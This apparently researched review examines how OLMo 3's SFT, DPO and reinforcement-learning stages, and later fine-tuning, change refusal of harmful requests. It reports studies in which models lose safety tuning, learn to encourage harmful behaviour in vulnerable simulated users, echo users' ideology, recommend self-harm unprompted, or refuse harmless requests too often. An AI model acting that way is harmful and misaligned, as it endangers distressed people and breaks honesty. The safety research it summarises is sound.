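OLMo 3 has two main branches. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both branches go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, because Ettinger and colleagues found that this raised its benchmark scores.

| Stage | Prompts | Share from safety datasets | Who wrote the answers |
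|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT (7B) | 2.27 million | 4% | Mostly other reasoning models; DeepSeek R1 for the safety prompts |
| Instruct SFT | 2.15 million | 5% | Mostly other models, with GPT-4.1 replacing older GPT answers |
| Think DPO | 200,000 | 6% | Qwen3 32B (preferred) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Instruct DPO | 260,000 | 10% | The same two models, plus a pool of models ranked by a GPT judge |
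| Think reinforcement learning | 105,000 | None | The model in training |
| Instruct reinforcement learning | 172,000 | None | The model in training |

The safety prompts come from three public datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Ettinger and colleagues count them by dataset rather than by type of harm, so the totals don't show how many concern suicide or self-harm.

Most of the DPO pairs were made by delta learning, in which a large Qwen model writes the preferred answer and a Qwen model about fifty times smaller writes the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two. The developers adopted this method after imitation had stopped working. Training an early Think model to imitate the large model's answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas using the same answers as the preferred answers in DPO pairs raised the score to 72.9.

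Instruct's developers added pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4.1. Their first attempt did not improve on older data, probably because all the competing answers were good. They then included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. This should reduce the number of near-identical pairs, which did the most damage in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

However, a model that gives much better answers in general isn't necessarily safer. A pair of answers to a harmful request trains the model to refuse only if the large model refused and the small one complied. If both complied, DPO rewards the more competent harmful answer. On the developers' own safety score, where higher is safer, Qwen3 32B without reasoning gets 81.6, compared with 89.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after SFT. Many of the preferred answers in Instruct's DPO data therefore came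 from a model that scored lower on safety than the one being trained on them. In the Think branch, Qwen3 32B with reasoning scores slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter Think model, at 69.0 compared with 65.8.

The Instruct pairs also include 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations in which only the last reply differs. They make up under 4 per cent of the total, but they give the model some practice in continuing a conversation, which matters when a person says more after a first disclosure.

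Reinforcement learning covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Programs check answers in the first three. For chat, Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1 for quality, sometimes against a reference answer. It would score answers to any message from a distressed person in the same way, with no separate safety reward. The developers also dropped the Kullback-Leibler penalty, which in classic RLHF keeps the model close to its starting point. They report that this didn't cause over-optimisation, but without the penalty the objective has no term that would preserve refusals learned earlier.

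### An audit of twelve checkpoints

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints on 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and the 1,200 public demonstration prompts of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each checkpoint wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answer unsafe if it gave substantive help with the harmful request.

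The last column gives the results from SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small Mistral model that applies a looser standard for what counts as help.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
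| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

The biggest improvement came with SFT. The base model's figures should be interpreted cautiously because it received the prompts as plain text to continue, while the later checkpoints received them as chat messages. A base model's response can also contain no help just because it goes off topic.

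After DPO, the unsafe rate rose by 2.3 to 4.4 points in both branches on both prompt sets. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rises were larger, at about 11 points in each branch. Reinforcement learning then lowered the Think model's rate on both prompt sets. In the Instruct branch, it lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench but raised it slightly on AILuminate, where the finished model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the SFT checkpoint.

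The finished Think model was less safe than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The two branches were trained on different data, but reasoning may contribute to the gap. Latif and colleagues also tested four Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate of all four, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance.

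The other five checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their results depended heavily on what the training rewarded. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on instruction following had an unsafe rate of 10.3 per cent, while the one trained on general chat had 55.7 per cent, well above the base model's rate. The chat result is consistent with a reward for helpfulness that doesn't cover safety. The low rate for instruction following is harder to explain. It may not reflect refusal, because an answer can satisfy a formatting rule without being useful.

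### Noise and disagreement between judges

Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 3.0 per cent in one run and 3.9 per cent in the other. On AILuminate, the rates were 4.8 and 5.4 per cent. Only about 60 per cent of the answers were identical in both runs, even though the model was supposed to choose the most probable token every time. The finished Instruct model also had an unsafe rate of 3.9 per cent on SORRY-Bench, so there is no clear difference between it and the SFT checkpoint on that benchmark.

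The rise after DPO is larger than this variation, but on SORRY-Bench the number of unsafe answers rose only from 13 to 23. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 1.8 to 5.0 per cent before DPO and 3.5 to 7.8 per cent after it. On AILuminate the intervals do not overlap, at about 3.8 to 6.2 per cent and 7.4 to 10.7 per cent, so chance is a much less likely explanation. The paper does not include a paired test of the change from SFT to DPO, which would be more sensitive because it would compare the two checkpoints prompt by prompt.

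Nobody checked the judge against human labels. In a separate comparison in which three models judged the same answers, Claude Haiku marked about 23 per cent as unsafe, a GPT model 16 per cent and Claude Opus 11 per cent. When the judges disagreed, Haiku was often the only one to mark an answer unsafe, typically because the answer was a borderline explanation or discussed a harmful subject at length. A judge with this tendency could penalise a model for giving longer answers, or for discussing suicide carefully and openly, as prevention guidance recommends.

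Latif and colleagues report that the judges ranked checkpoints in nearly the same order, but their examples include an exception. Haiku gave the RL-Zero chat model a higher unsafe rate than the base model (67 versus 50 per cent). The GPT model gave the two similar rates (31 and 33 per cent), and Opus gave the chat model a lower rate (21 versus 28 per cent). The claim that chat rewards made the model less safe than its base therefore depends on the judge.

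The developers' own tests don't consistently show a loss of safety after DPO either. Higher scores are safer in this table.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Only the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored lower after DPO. Latif and colleagues found losses in the two 7-billion-parameter models they audited, while the developers found small gains in the same models. The evidence that the unsafe rate rises is reasonably good for AILuminate's prompts with Haiku as judge, but weak for OLMo 3 in general.

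Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its temperature, which determines how often it picks less probable words. This setting can matter as much as the training stage. For the Instruct SFT checkpoint, the unsafe rate on AILuminate stayed between 5.2 and 6.4 per cent up to a temperature of 1.0 but reached 14.1 per cent at 1.3, a bigger increase than the one after DPO.

### Refusal after a run of helpful answers

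Latif and colleagues tested each prompt on its own. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) studied how earlier turns in a conversation affect refusal, using the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. Before each harmful request, they inserted invented exchanges, some in which the assistant helped with something harmful and others in which it answered a harmless question. They drew 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, ran each with two random selections of these exchanges, and used the classifier WildGuard to decide whether the model had refused.

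They then fitted a formula for the odds of compliance, meaning the chance that the model complies divided by the chance that it refuses:

log(odds of compliance) = a + b · log(harmful examples + 1) + c · log(harmless examples + 1)

The number c measures the effect of the harmless examples on compliance. It was 0.0919 after SFT, −0.0114 after DPO and −0.0118 after reinforcement learning, and only the SFT value differs significantly from zero. By this formula, adding 31 harmless examples multiplies the SFT checkpoint's odds of compliance by about 1.4, which would raise a compliance rate of 30 per cent to 37 per cent. The same examples would make almost no difference after DPO.

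Dai and Patel suggest that after SFT, refusal was still tied to the model's general willingness to cooperate, so a series of helpful answers weakened it, and that the two separated during DPO. Unlike an ordinary chat, every conversation behind these figures also contained at least eight examples of the assistant helping with harm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that harmless conversation alone, such as an hour of homework help, would make the SFT checkpoint less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

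A model should not always ignore earlier turns, because a user's earlier distress can change how an ambiguous request should be read. Dai and Patel tested whether harmless turns make a model more compliant. That is a separate question from whether DPO also affects how well a model retains a disclosure.

The effect also varies between model families. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, harmless examples made harmful compliance less likely, but in gpt-oss-20b they made it slightly more likely. Dai and Patel had checkpoints from each stage only for OLMo, so they based their description of preference optimisation as the critical stage on one model.

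DPO could raise the average unsafe rate and still make refusals steadier, which in the formula would mean a higher a and a lower c. The two studies can't establish this, because one tested a 7-billion-parameter model on single prompts and the other tested a 32-billion-parameter model on long, artificial conversations. Latif and colleagues also counted only answers that gave real help, while Dai and Patel counted everything except a refusal, including a safe redirection. Dai and Patel report that the finished model complied 15.7 per cent of the time without any examples, but they don't report this rate for the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Those figures would have shown whether DPO changed the starting level. All the checkpoints are public, so another team could run both tests on the same models.

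### Why the stages do not isolate DPO

Between Instruct's SFT and its DPO, the number of prompts fell by almost nine-tenths, the share of safety prompts doubled, and different models wrote the answers. Any of these changes could have raised the unsafe rate, even if DPO's loss function had no effect on it. The preferred answers may have been less safe than those the model already gave. The nine-tenths of pairs that were not about safety may also have made the model more willing to comply with requests, as ordinary chat preference data did in Lu and colleagues' experiments on a much smaller OLMo model. Likelihood displacement is also possible, but less likely because the developers favoured pairs with contrasting answers.

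The developers came close to a fair comparison when they trained the same checkpoint on Qwen3 32B's answers, once by imitation and once with DPO. They also compared reinforcement learning with and without a DPO stage before it. For both comparisons, they published scores for mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, but not for safety.

Ettinger and colleagues' most informative result on safety comes from a comparison in which only the length of training changed. When they continued reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the data had no safety category. In contrast, refusals became less common when Lu and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic. The difference may come from the chat prompts in the Think model's training, because the judge that scored the responses could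 have rewarded refusals. Ettinger and colleagues don't discuss the rise.

The developers also chose each published checkpoint from several candidates. For DPO, they tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, then compared the resulting models by benchmark scores and informal conversations, which they call "vibe tests". A different choice, or another random seed, might have produced a model with similar general abilities but a different unsafe rate.

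### No separate figures for self-harm

None of these studies reports results on suicide and self-harm for each training stage. Ettinger and colleagues publish a single safety score for each checkpoint, and Dai and Patel pool all their harmful requests. One of AILuminate's twelve categories covers suicide and self-harm, but Latif and colleagues give results for that category only for two reference models outside the OLMo family, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A safety classifier rated all 100 answers from each model as safe.

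Latif and colleagues have published their labels for individual answers, so a breakdown may need little more than counting, but it would be imprecise. The category has about 100 prompts, so a rise in the unsafe rate from 5 to 9 per cent would mean about four more unsafe answers, which could easily be chance. SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts in each category.

The audit uses only harmful requests, so it does not measure over-refusal. The SFT checkpoint's low unsafe rate could therefore come partly from refusing too much, and adding more harmful requests would not show whether it does.

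## Fine-tuning experiments: what safety tuning survives further training

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people train it further on medical questions, customer chats, mathematics or another language. The resulting model often refuses fewer harmful requests, even when the new data contains nothing harmful, and a hundred examples can be enough to cause this. A small amount of safety training can bring refusals back, which suggests that much of what the model learned about refusing survives. The size of the loss is uncertain because results can shift by several points with a different random seed, and some models that researchers describe as having lost their safety tuning never had any.

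### What a fine-tune can inherit

Fine-tuned models may give the same dangerous answer for different reasons. A model fine-tuned from a base model inherits no safety tuning. One fine-tuned from the finished assistant can lose some of its safety tuning by accident, while others are trained deliberately to remove it. Only accidental loss shows that ordinary training damages safety tuning.

These cases are easy to confuse, as with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and its record on the Hugging Face website (WeiboAI, *VibeThinker-3B*, 2026) lists the same starting point. Latif and colleagues instead treat it as a reasoning-tuned version of a different model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is a finished assistant. Their judge rated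 15.4 per cent of VibeThinker-3B's responses to 200 harmful prompts as unsafe, compared with 10.5 per cent for the Qwen assistant. On their assumption about its origin, the difference looks like a loss of safety of about 5 points.

The developers trained VibeThinker-3B on mathematics, code, science, general chat and instruction following. The last stage includes some "general alignment examples", but the reward models for open-ended answers score helpfulness, coherence, instruction following and redundancy. The developers describe no training to refuse requests. VibeThinker-3B therefore had no safety tuning that further training could remove, and any refusals it gives probably come from the stronger models that wrote its example answers.

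Even the comparison with the Qwen assistant is uncertain, because it depends on how missing answers are counted. In Latif and colleagues' larger audit, VibeThinker-3B finished its reasoning and gave an answer to only 63.8 per cent of AILuminate's prompts. The judge rated 18.3 per cent of those answers unsafe, against 15.5 per cent for the Qwen assistant. If missing answers counted as safe, VibeThinker-3B's rate would fall to 11.7 per cent, below the Qwen assistant's, but those answers are missing because the model ran out of space, not because it refused.

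The gap is much wider among smaller reasoning models. VibeThinker-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave unsafe answers to about 55 per cent of the AILuminate prompts they answered, five times the rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The audit doesn't establish that the two models were trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so this difference doesn't show that further training weakened safety tuning.

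In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) show that the effect of further training on a model's safety depends on its earlier safety training. They taught the Llama 2 7B base model to follow instructions, once without safety data and once with about 7,700 safety examples, then trained both versions on the harmless, general-purpose Alpaca instructions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3.3 to 32.3 per cent in the version with safety data and fell from 63.3 to 55.3 per cent in the version without it.

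The clearest example of reasoning training accidentally weakening safety tuning is still Lu and colleagues' small OLMo model, which refused less after training on arithmetic. They had measured its refusals beforehand, a baseline that the comparisons of Qwen reasoning models lack.

Averages over published models can combine all three situations. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight related models, which scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average. One of the eight is the Llama base model, which scored 17.5 points lower but had no safety tuning to lose. Without it, the average difference is 3.1 points. The remaining seven include a model altered to remove refusals and another that scored 6.2 points higher than Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

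Han and Takahashi found that four models related to Qwen3-1.7B did not become less safe on average. The models' overall scores dropped mainly because they refused more harmless requests. Further training can therefore make a model worse at responding to disclosures without making it more likely to help someone self-harm.

Deliberately removing safety tuning can weaken it much more than accidental loss does. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which assistants that had refused all unsafe test instructions refused only about 1 per cent of them after retraining.

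### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

The best-known evidence that further training can accidentally weaken safety tuning dates from 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-tuned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and on Dolly, two general instruction datasets not meant to cause harm. According to Fraser and colleagues, both models gave more harmful answers on average afterwards. Other researchers have since found similar losses in newer models and after training on school mathematics problems.

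Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that models can quickly lose much of their safety tuning. Models that had given almost no unsafe answers to a set of harmful prompts gave them up to 85.7 per cent of the time after training on 100 harmless examples. When a model trained to answer science questions was fine-tuned in the same way, its accuracy fell by only about 10 per cent. A developer who tested only a model's knowledge might miss the loss of safety.

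One explanation is that a few training examples cause most of the damage to safety tuning. Each example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and some harmless examples may push them in roughly the same direction as harmful ones. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 harmless examples chosen for this similarity raised the success rate of attacks to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 chosen at random.

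Guo and colleagues instead found that random examples and those that conflicted little with safety weakened refusals about as much as the examples that conflicted most. Both groups trained models on the selected data, so both results come from intervention rather than correlation. Together they suggest that conflicting examples can weaken refusals but aren't necessary for that to happen. Differences in models and training settings may explain why random data weakened refusals much more in one experiment than in the other.

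### Safety data that resembles later training data

Hsiung and colleagues propose that safety tuning is more fragile when its examples resemble the data that someone later uses for fine-tuning. They reason that the model learns to be safe on a narrow range of text, and that further training on similar text then overwrites what it learned.

To test this, the researchers measured how similarly a model represented each safety example and each example from a later task. They selected the 5,000 most similar safety examples, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B on each set, then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca. They also repeated the fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in, equal in number to 3 per cent of the Alpaca data. The table shows the rates of harmful answers, so lower is safer.

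| Original safety data | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| 5,000 most similar to Alpaca | 7.0% | 44.7% | 27.7% |
| 5,000 chosen at random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 23.0% |
| 5,000 least similar to Alpaca | 6.7% | 39.7% | 17.3% |
| All, about 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% |

The models trained on the three sets of 5,000 looked almost equally good before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model with the least similar safety data did best, by 5 points in ordinary fine-tuning and by 10.3 points when the fine-tuning data included safety examples. But using all the safety data helped more than using only the least similar part, unless the developer also added safety examples later.

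The effect was also uneven. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random set did worst after further training on Alpaca, at 56.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for the most similar set. When the later data was openly harmful, the least similar set of 5,000 examples did slightly worse than the most similar one. On a dataset of chat summaries, the difference was about 3 points in the expected direction.

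The researchers changed the safety data and retrained the model, so this is experimental evidence. But the sets may also have differed in topic or format, so it doesn't show that similarity itself caused the difference. If similarity is the cause, a charity that fine-tunes a model on supportive conversations might weaken the safety behaviour it most needs to keep, because those conversations resemble any safety examples about suicide the model had seen.

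### Stock refusals and answers that fit the request

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of safety tuning during further training to the wording of refusals. They gave two assistants 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary prompts. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful prompts began "I cannot provide information". Answers to ordinary prompts varied far more, and the most common opening appeared in only about 1 per cent of them.

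One hypothesis is that a stock refusal is a habit with little connection to the rest of what the model has learned about language. It is easy to learn because the same few words suit every harmful prompt, and later training can easily displace it. In one experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. Answers written for each prompt did not collapse into one fixed text.

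A model can be trained on answers that explain what is wrong with a particular request and offer a safer direction, rather than on stock refusals. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training models on each kind of answer and then on benign data. The figures are the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge scored at least 3 on a five-point scale of harm.

| Starting model and safety prompts | Type of safety answer | After safety training | After further training |
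|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Stock refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Fitted to the request | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | Stock refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | Fitted to the request | 10.5% | 70.1% |

The models trained on fitted answers were safer than those trained on stock refusals both before and after further training, but they didn't consistently lose less safety. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 29.9 points with fitted answers and 25.6 with stock refusals, while Mistral's rose by 59.6 and 62.6. Fitted answers clearly reduced the increase only in a third comparison, which used safety prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, from 38.0 to 25.5 points. Much of their advantage after further training therefore existed before it, and even the best models ended up giving harmful answers more than half the time.

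The training comparison is an intervention and supports the practical advice to avoid stock refusals, but the evidence for the explanation behind it is weaker. Stock refusals produced much larger gradients than fitted answers, which is consistent with an isolated habit. But the fitted answers also differed in length and content, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes using the gradients.

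The researchers produced their examples by asking a model to analyse how and why an instruction was harmful. Such an analysis could be a suitable reply to a request for help with fraud, but a suicidal person might take it as a lecture.

### Refusals that remain inside the model

Guo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. They call this link routing and place it in the model's last layers, where its internal representation of a request is turned into words.

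Part of the evidence comes from sharpness, a measure of how strongly a small change in the weights can affect the probability of a particular answer. Safety training made refusals much less sensitive to such changes in most of the network. After further training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals increased 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, while that of answers to science questions increased only 1.2-fold. This evidence is correlational because refusals and sharpness changed together, and either might have resulted from some other effect of training.

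The researchers also converted the model's intermediate states directly into next-word predictions. The signal for refusal still grew in the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but the signal for compliance appeared earlier and became stronger. This result, also observational, suggests that the information needed for refusal is still present, but it does not show that the model would use it.

To test causation, they copied internal states between the safe model and its fine-tuned version while both processed the same prompt, and measured whether the balance between refusal and compliance shifted. The final layer had the largest influence. This supports the idea that late processing controls the switch, but the result would be expected anyway, because hardly any computation remains after the final layer and replacing its state replaces most of what determines the next word.

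The ease of recovery is more persuasive evidence that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A few safety examples restored refusals, which would be surprising if the model had to learn the difference from scratch. Starting the answer with refusal-like words also halved the rate of successful attacks without changing the weights. That result is less informative, because a model whose answer already begins with "I cannot" would probably refuse almost any request.

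Two gentler forms of fine-tuning reduced the early damage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. Both helped less as the fine-tuning data grew. These experiments show that the fine-tuning method affects how much damage occurs, but they are weaker evidence that sharpness is the cause, because either method may also limit other changes to the model.

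### How much trivial changes affect the result

Researchers usually run a fine-tuning experiment once. To test how reliable a single run is, Fraser and colleagues saved 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained on Alpaca and Dolly, with 14,624 examples from each, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The seed affects details such as the order of the examples, and no developer would choose one for safety reasons.

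The biggest gap was between copies of Llama trained on Dolly for four passes through the data. With one seed, the model fulfilled 73 per cent of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests, and with another 82 per cent, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference came from the testing, because the models' answers were partly random. When the researchers tested one fine-tuned model five times, its score varied more than the original model's did.

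A higher temperature raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. With more passes through the training data, harmfulness increased or stayed high. Many of the 3- to 5-point differences between Hsiung and colleagues' sets of safety data are smaller than the gap between two seeds here, so a single difference of that size is weak evidence.

The content of the data made a more consistent difference. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the questions in both datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, although the questions and training method were the same. This suggests that new content or style causes the damage, rather than updating the weights alone.

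Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions. If they used the base versions, part of the increase in harmfulness came from base models learning to follow instructions rather than from assistants becoming less likely to refuse. The variation between seeds would still be real, but the experiment would be weaker evidence about whether safety tuning survives further training.

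Answers labelled "fulfilled" can also differ greatly in how harmful they are. For requests to write hate speech, the researchers scored the toxicity of the answers separately. One Llama answer was labelled "fulfilled" although its content was essentially harmless, while a Mistral answer to the same request was highly toxic. Scoring harm separately would also help with self-harm requests, because an answer may engage with a dangerous question without giving dangerous help.

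### Rewards from vulnerable users

An app developer might fine-tune a model on user ratings instead of example answers. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested what happens when some users reward harmful advice. They used GRPO to train 11 assistants with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the users and predicted how satisfied they would be.

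In one setting, Therapy Talk, the assistant acted as a life coach for simulated users with problems such as temptation towards substance abuse. Half the users wanted sound advice. The rest were insecure and easily persuaded, and preferred to be told to give in. The assistant received a description of these traits, so it could learn to treat the two groups differently. A separate model scored how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour.

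Some assistants learned to target the vulnerable users, but in this setting the larger ones generally did so less. The correlation between model size and the gap in harmful encouragement was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap. Part of the explanation, as the most successful answers show, is that larger models could get high ratings with a warmer or more personal reply, without recommending the harmful behaviour.

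The pattern reversed in two other settings. The correlation was +0.81 when a general-purpose assistant gave advice on a harmful activity that the user had not yet tried. It was +0.72 for political questions, where the harmful behaviour was echoing the user's ideology. In both settings, the assistant had to infer from the user's writing style what kind of answer would please them. In one example, an assistant encouraged a user seeking validation to start smoking for weight control, but offered a cautious new parent safer ways to manage stress.

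These correlations come from only 11 models and are not enough to show that size causes the difference. The explanation for the reversal has experimental support, because the researchers changed individual features of the settings and traced the reversal to ones such as the assistant's role and how openly the prompt revealed a user's vulnerability.

Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit vulnerable users. Scores on a benchmark of attempts to bypass safeguards had a correlation of −0.09 with exploitation in Therapy Talk. In the advice setting, models with safer sycophancy scores tended to exploit users less, with a correlation of −0.87, but this did not hold in Therapy Talk. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that refuses dangerous requests will stay safe when trained on the approval of distressed users.

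The average can also hide a sudden change. In Therapy Talk, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-Chat resisted harmful encouragement for the first half of training, then became worse than the two smaller Qwen models, so a safety test at the halfway point would have missed the decline.

Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on the assistant's own new answers (on-policy training) gave some protection, because a model that rarely encourages harm produces few harmful answers to reinforce. Off-policy training can bypass this protection. The simulated users had problems such as smoking and substance use, so the experiment doesn't measure encouragement of suicide. But it reproduces a situation that could arise in a support app, where a person in distress may prefer agreement to helpful advice.

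### Ordinary-looking data that leads to encouragement of self-harm

In the therapy simulation, the reward itself favoured harmful advice. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues describe a less visible risk. They used automated searches to find training data that looked ordinary but unexpectedly changed a model's behaviour. Their 6,575 datasets cover eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm.

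Each dataset had to make a model show the behaviour more often after fine-tuning, resemble normal post-training data, and be hard for a reader to connect with its effect. Most of the test prompts didn't mention the behaviour, so a model could recommend self-harm to someone who hadn't asked about it or mentioned wanting to die. Tests that contain only harmful requests would miss this failure.

Each dataset had about 150 examples. The searches used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but many of the datasets also affected larger models and other model families. The researchers compared the models' behaviour before and after fine-tuning, so this is evidence from intervention.

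Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and predicted a resulting behaviour correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86 per cent. Reading a dataset for upsetting or dangerous text is therefore not enough to establish that it is safe, though an automated review could help.

The researchers were searching for datasets with this effect, so the large number they found is weak evidence of how often it happens by accident. A dataset could qualify if at least three test answers showed the behaviour and its score was clearly above the original model's, so a model trained on one may have encouraged self-harm only occasionally. As an example of an accidental side effect, Ye and colleagues cite a set of business-skills data that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had increased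 dishonesty.

### Restoring refusals with 30 prompts

Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer with a method called ESPG, which needs only 30 different training prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. It works as follows:

1. The researchers make 30 slightly altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights.
2. Each copy answers ten prompts. While training, it also receives an instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones.
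3. A judge rewards refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to benign ones. Dangerous content in the visible reasoning also lowers the reward.
4. The method moves the model's weights towards the copies that scored well, while pulling them back slightly towards their original values.

The researchers repeated this for 300 rounds and chose the version from round 150, which scored highest on a separate set of prompts. They then removed the safety instruction and tested the model on 200 harmful prompts, with eight answers to each. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent. The model solved 92.5 per cent of 200 mathematics problems, one problem fewer than before.

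The pull towards the original weights appears to matter. Without it, the unsafe rate was 13.8 per cent, which could differ from the starting model's rate only by chance. The model trained with GRPO had an unsafe rate of 15.2 per cent and solved ten fewer mathematics problems. But that run used 1,000 prompts and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't establish that ESPG is the better algorithm.

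A full ESPG run used only 30 prompts but generated 90,000 answers, and the judge graded about 3,000 for each prompt. The GRPO run generated 19,200. The researchers estimate that ESPG still needed slightly less computation because it doesn't calculate gradients, but their estimate leaves out the judge. The experiments ran on eight high-end graphics processors, well beyond what most people who fine-tune a model at home would have.

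The improvement needs confirmation. Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to reward the model during training and to judge the final test, so the model may have learned to score well with that judge. They trained with one random seed and had already used the test prompts to assess earlier attempts. The rate also fell under SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 38.5 to 19.0 per cent on the original prompts, though the settings may not have matched. When the researchers reworded the prompts in 20 styles, the highest rate for any style fell from 58.8 to 23.4 per cent.

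The experiments did not properly test whether the repaired model refuses too much. This matters especially for self-harm because the judge gives full marks for safety to any answer that refuses, deflects, warns or moralises. Under the safety instruction, the model should refuse harmful requests, including those about self-harm, briefly and politely. A short refusal that expressed no concern would therefore earn full marks for safety, even if the request also revealed that the person was suicidal.

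Supervised fine-tuning may be a simpler repair. Latif and colleagues cite STAR-1, a separate project that trained a Qwen-based reasoning model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety. The model's average safety rate rose from 45.4 to 93.3 per cent. The results can't be ranked against ESPG's because the model and tests were different. Since VibeThinker-3B began as a base model, either method would give it much of its first safety tuning rather than restore tuning it had lost.

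### Patching the weights or filtering the data

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter requires no further training. They compare the internal activity of a safety-tuned assistant on different kinds of prompt, extract a direction associated with safe behaviour, and package it as a small change to the weights. An operator can add this change to any fine-tune of the same assistant and remove it if it causes problems.

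In the Llama group, the adapter raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points by which the group had trailed the original assistant. That average again includes the base model. Over-refusal and general ability changed little, so the adapter did not restore the knowledge these models had lost. Across safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability combined, it closed about 55 per cent of the gap.

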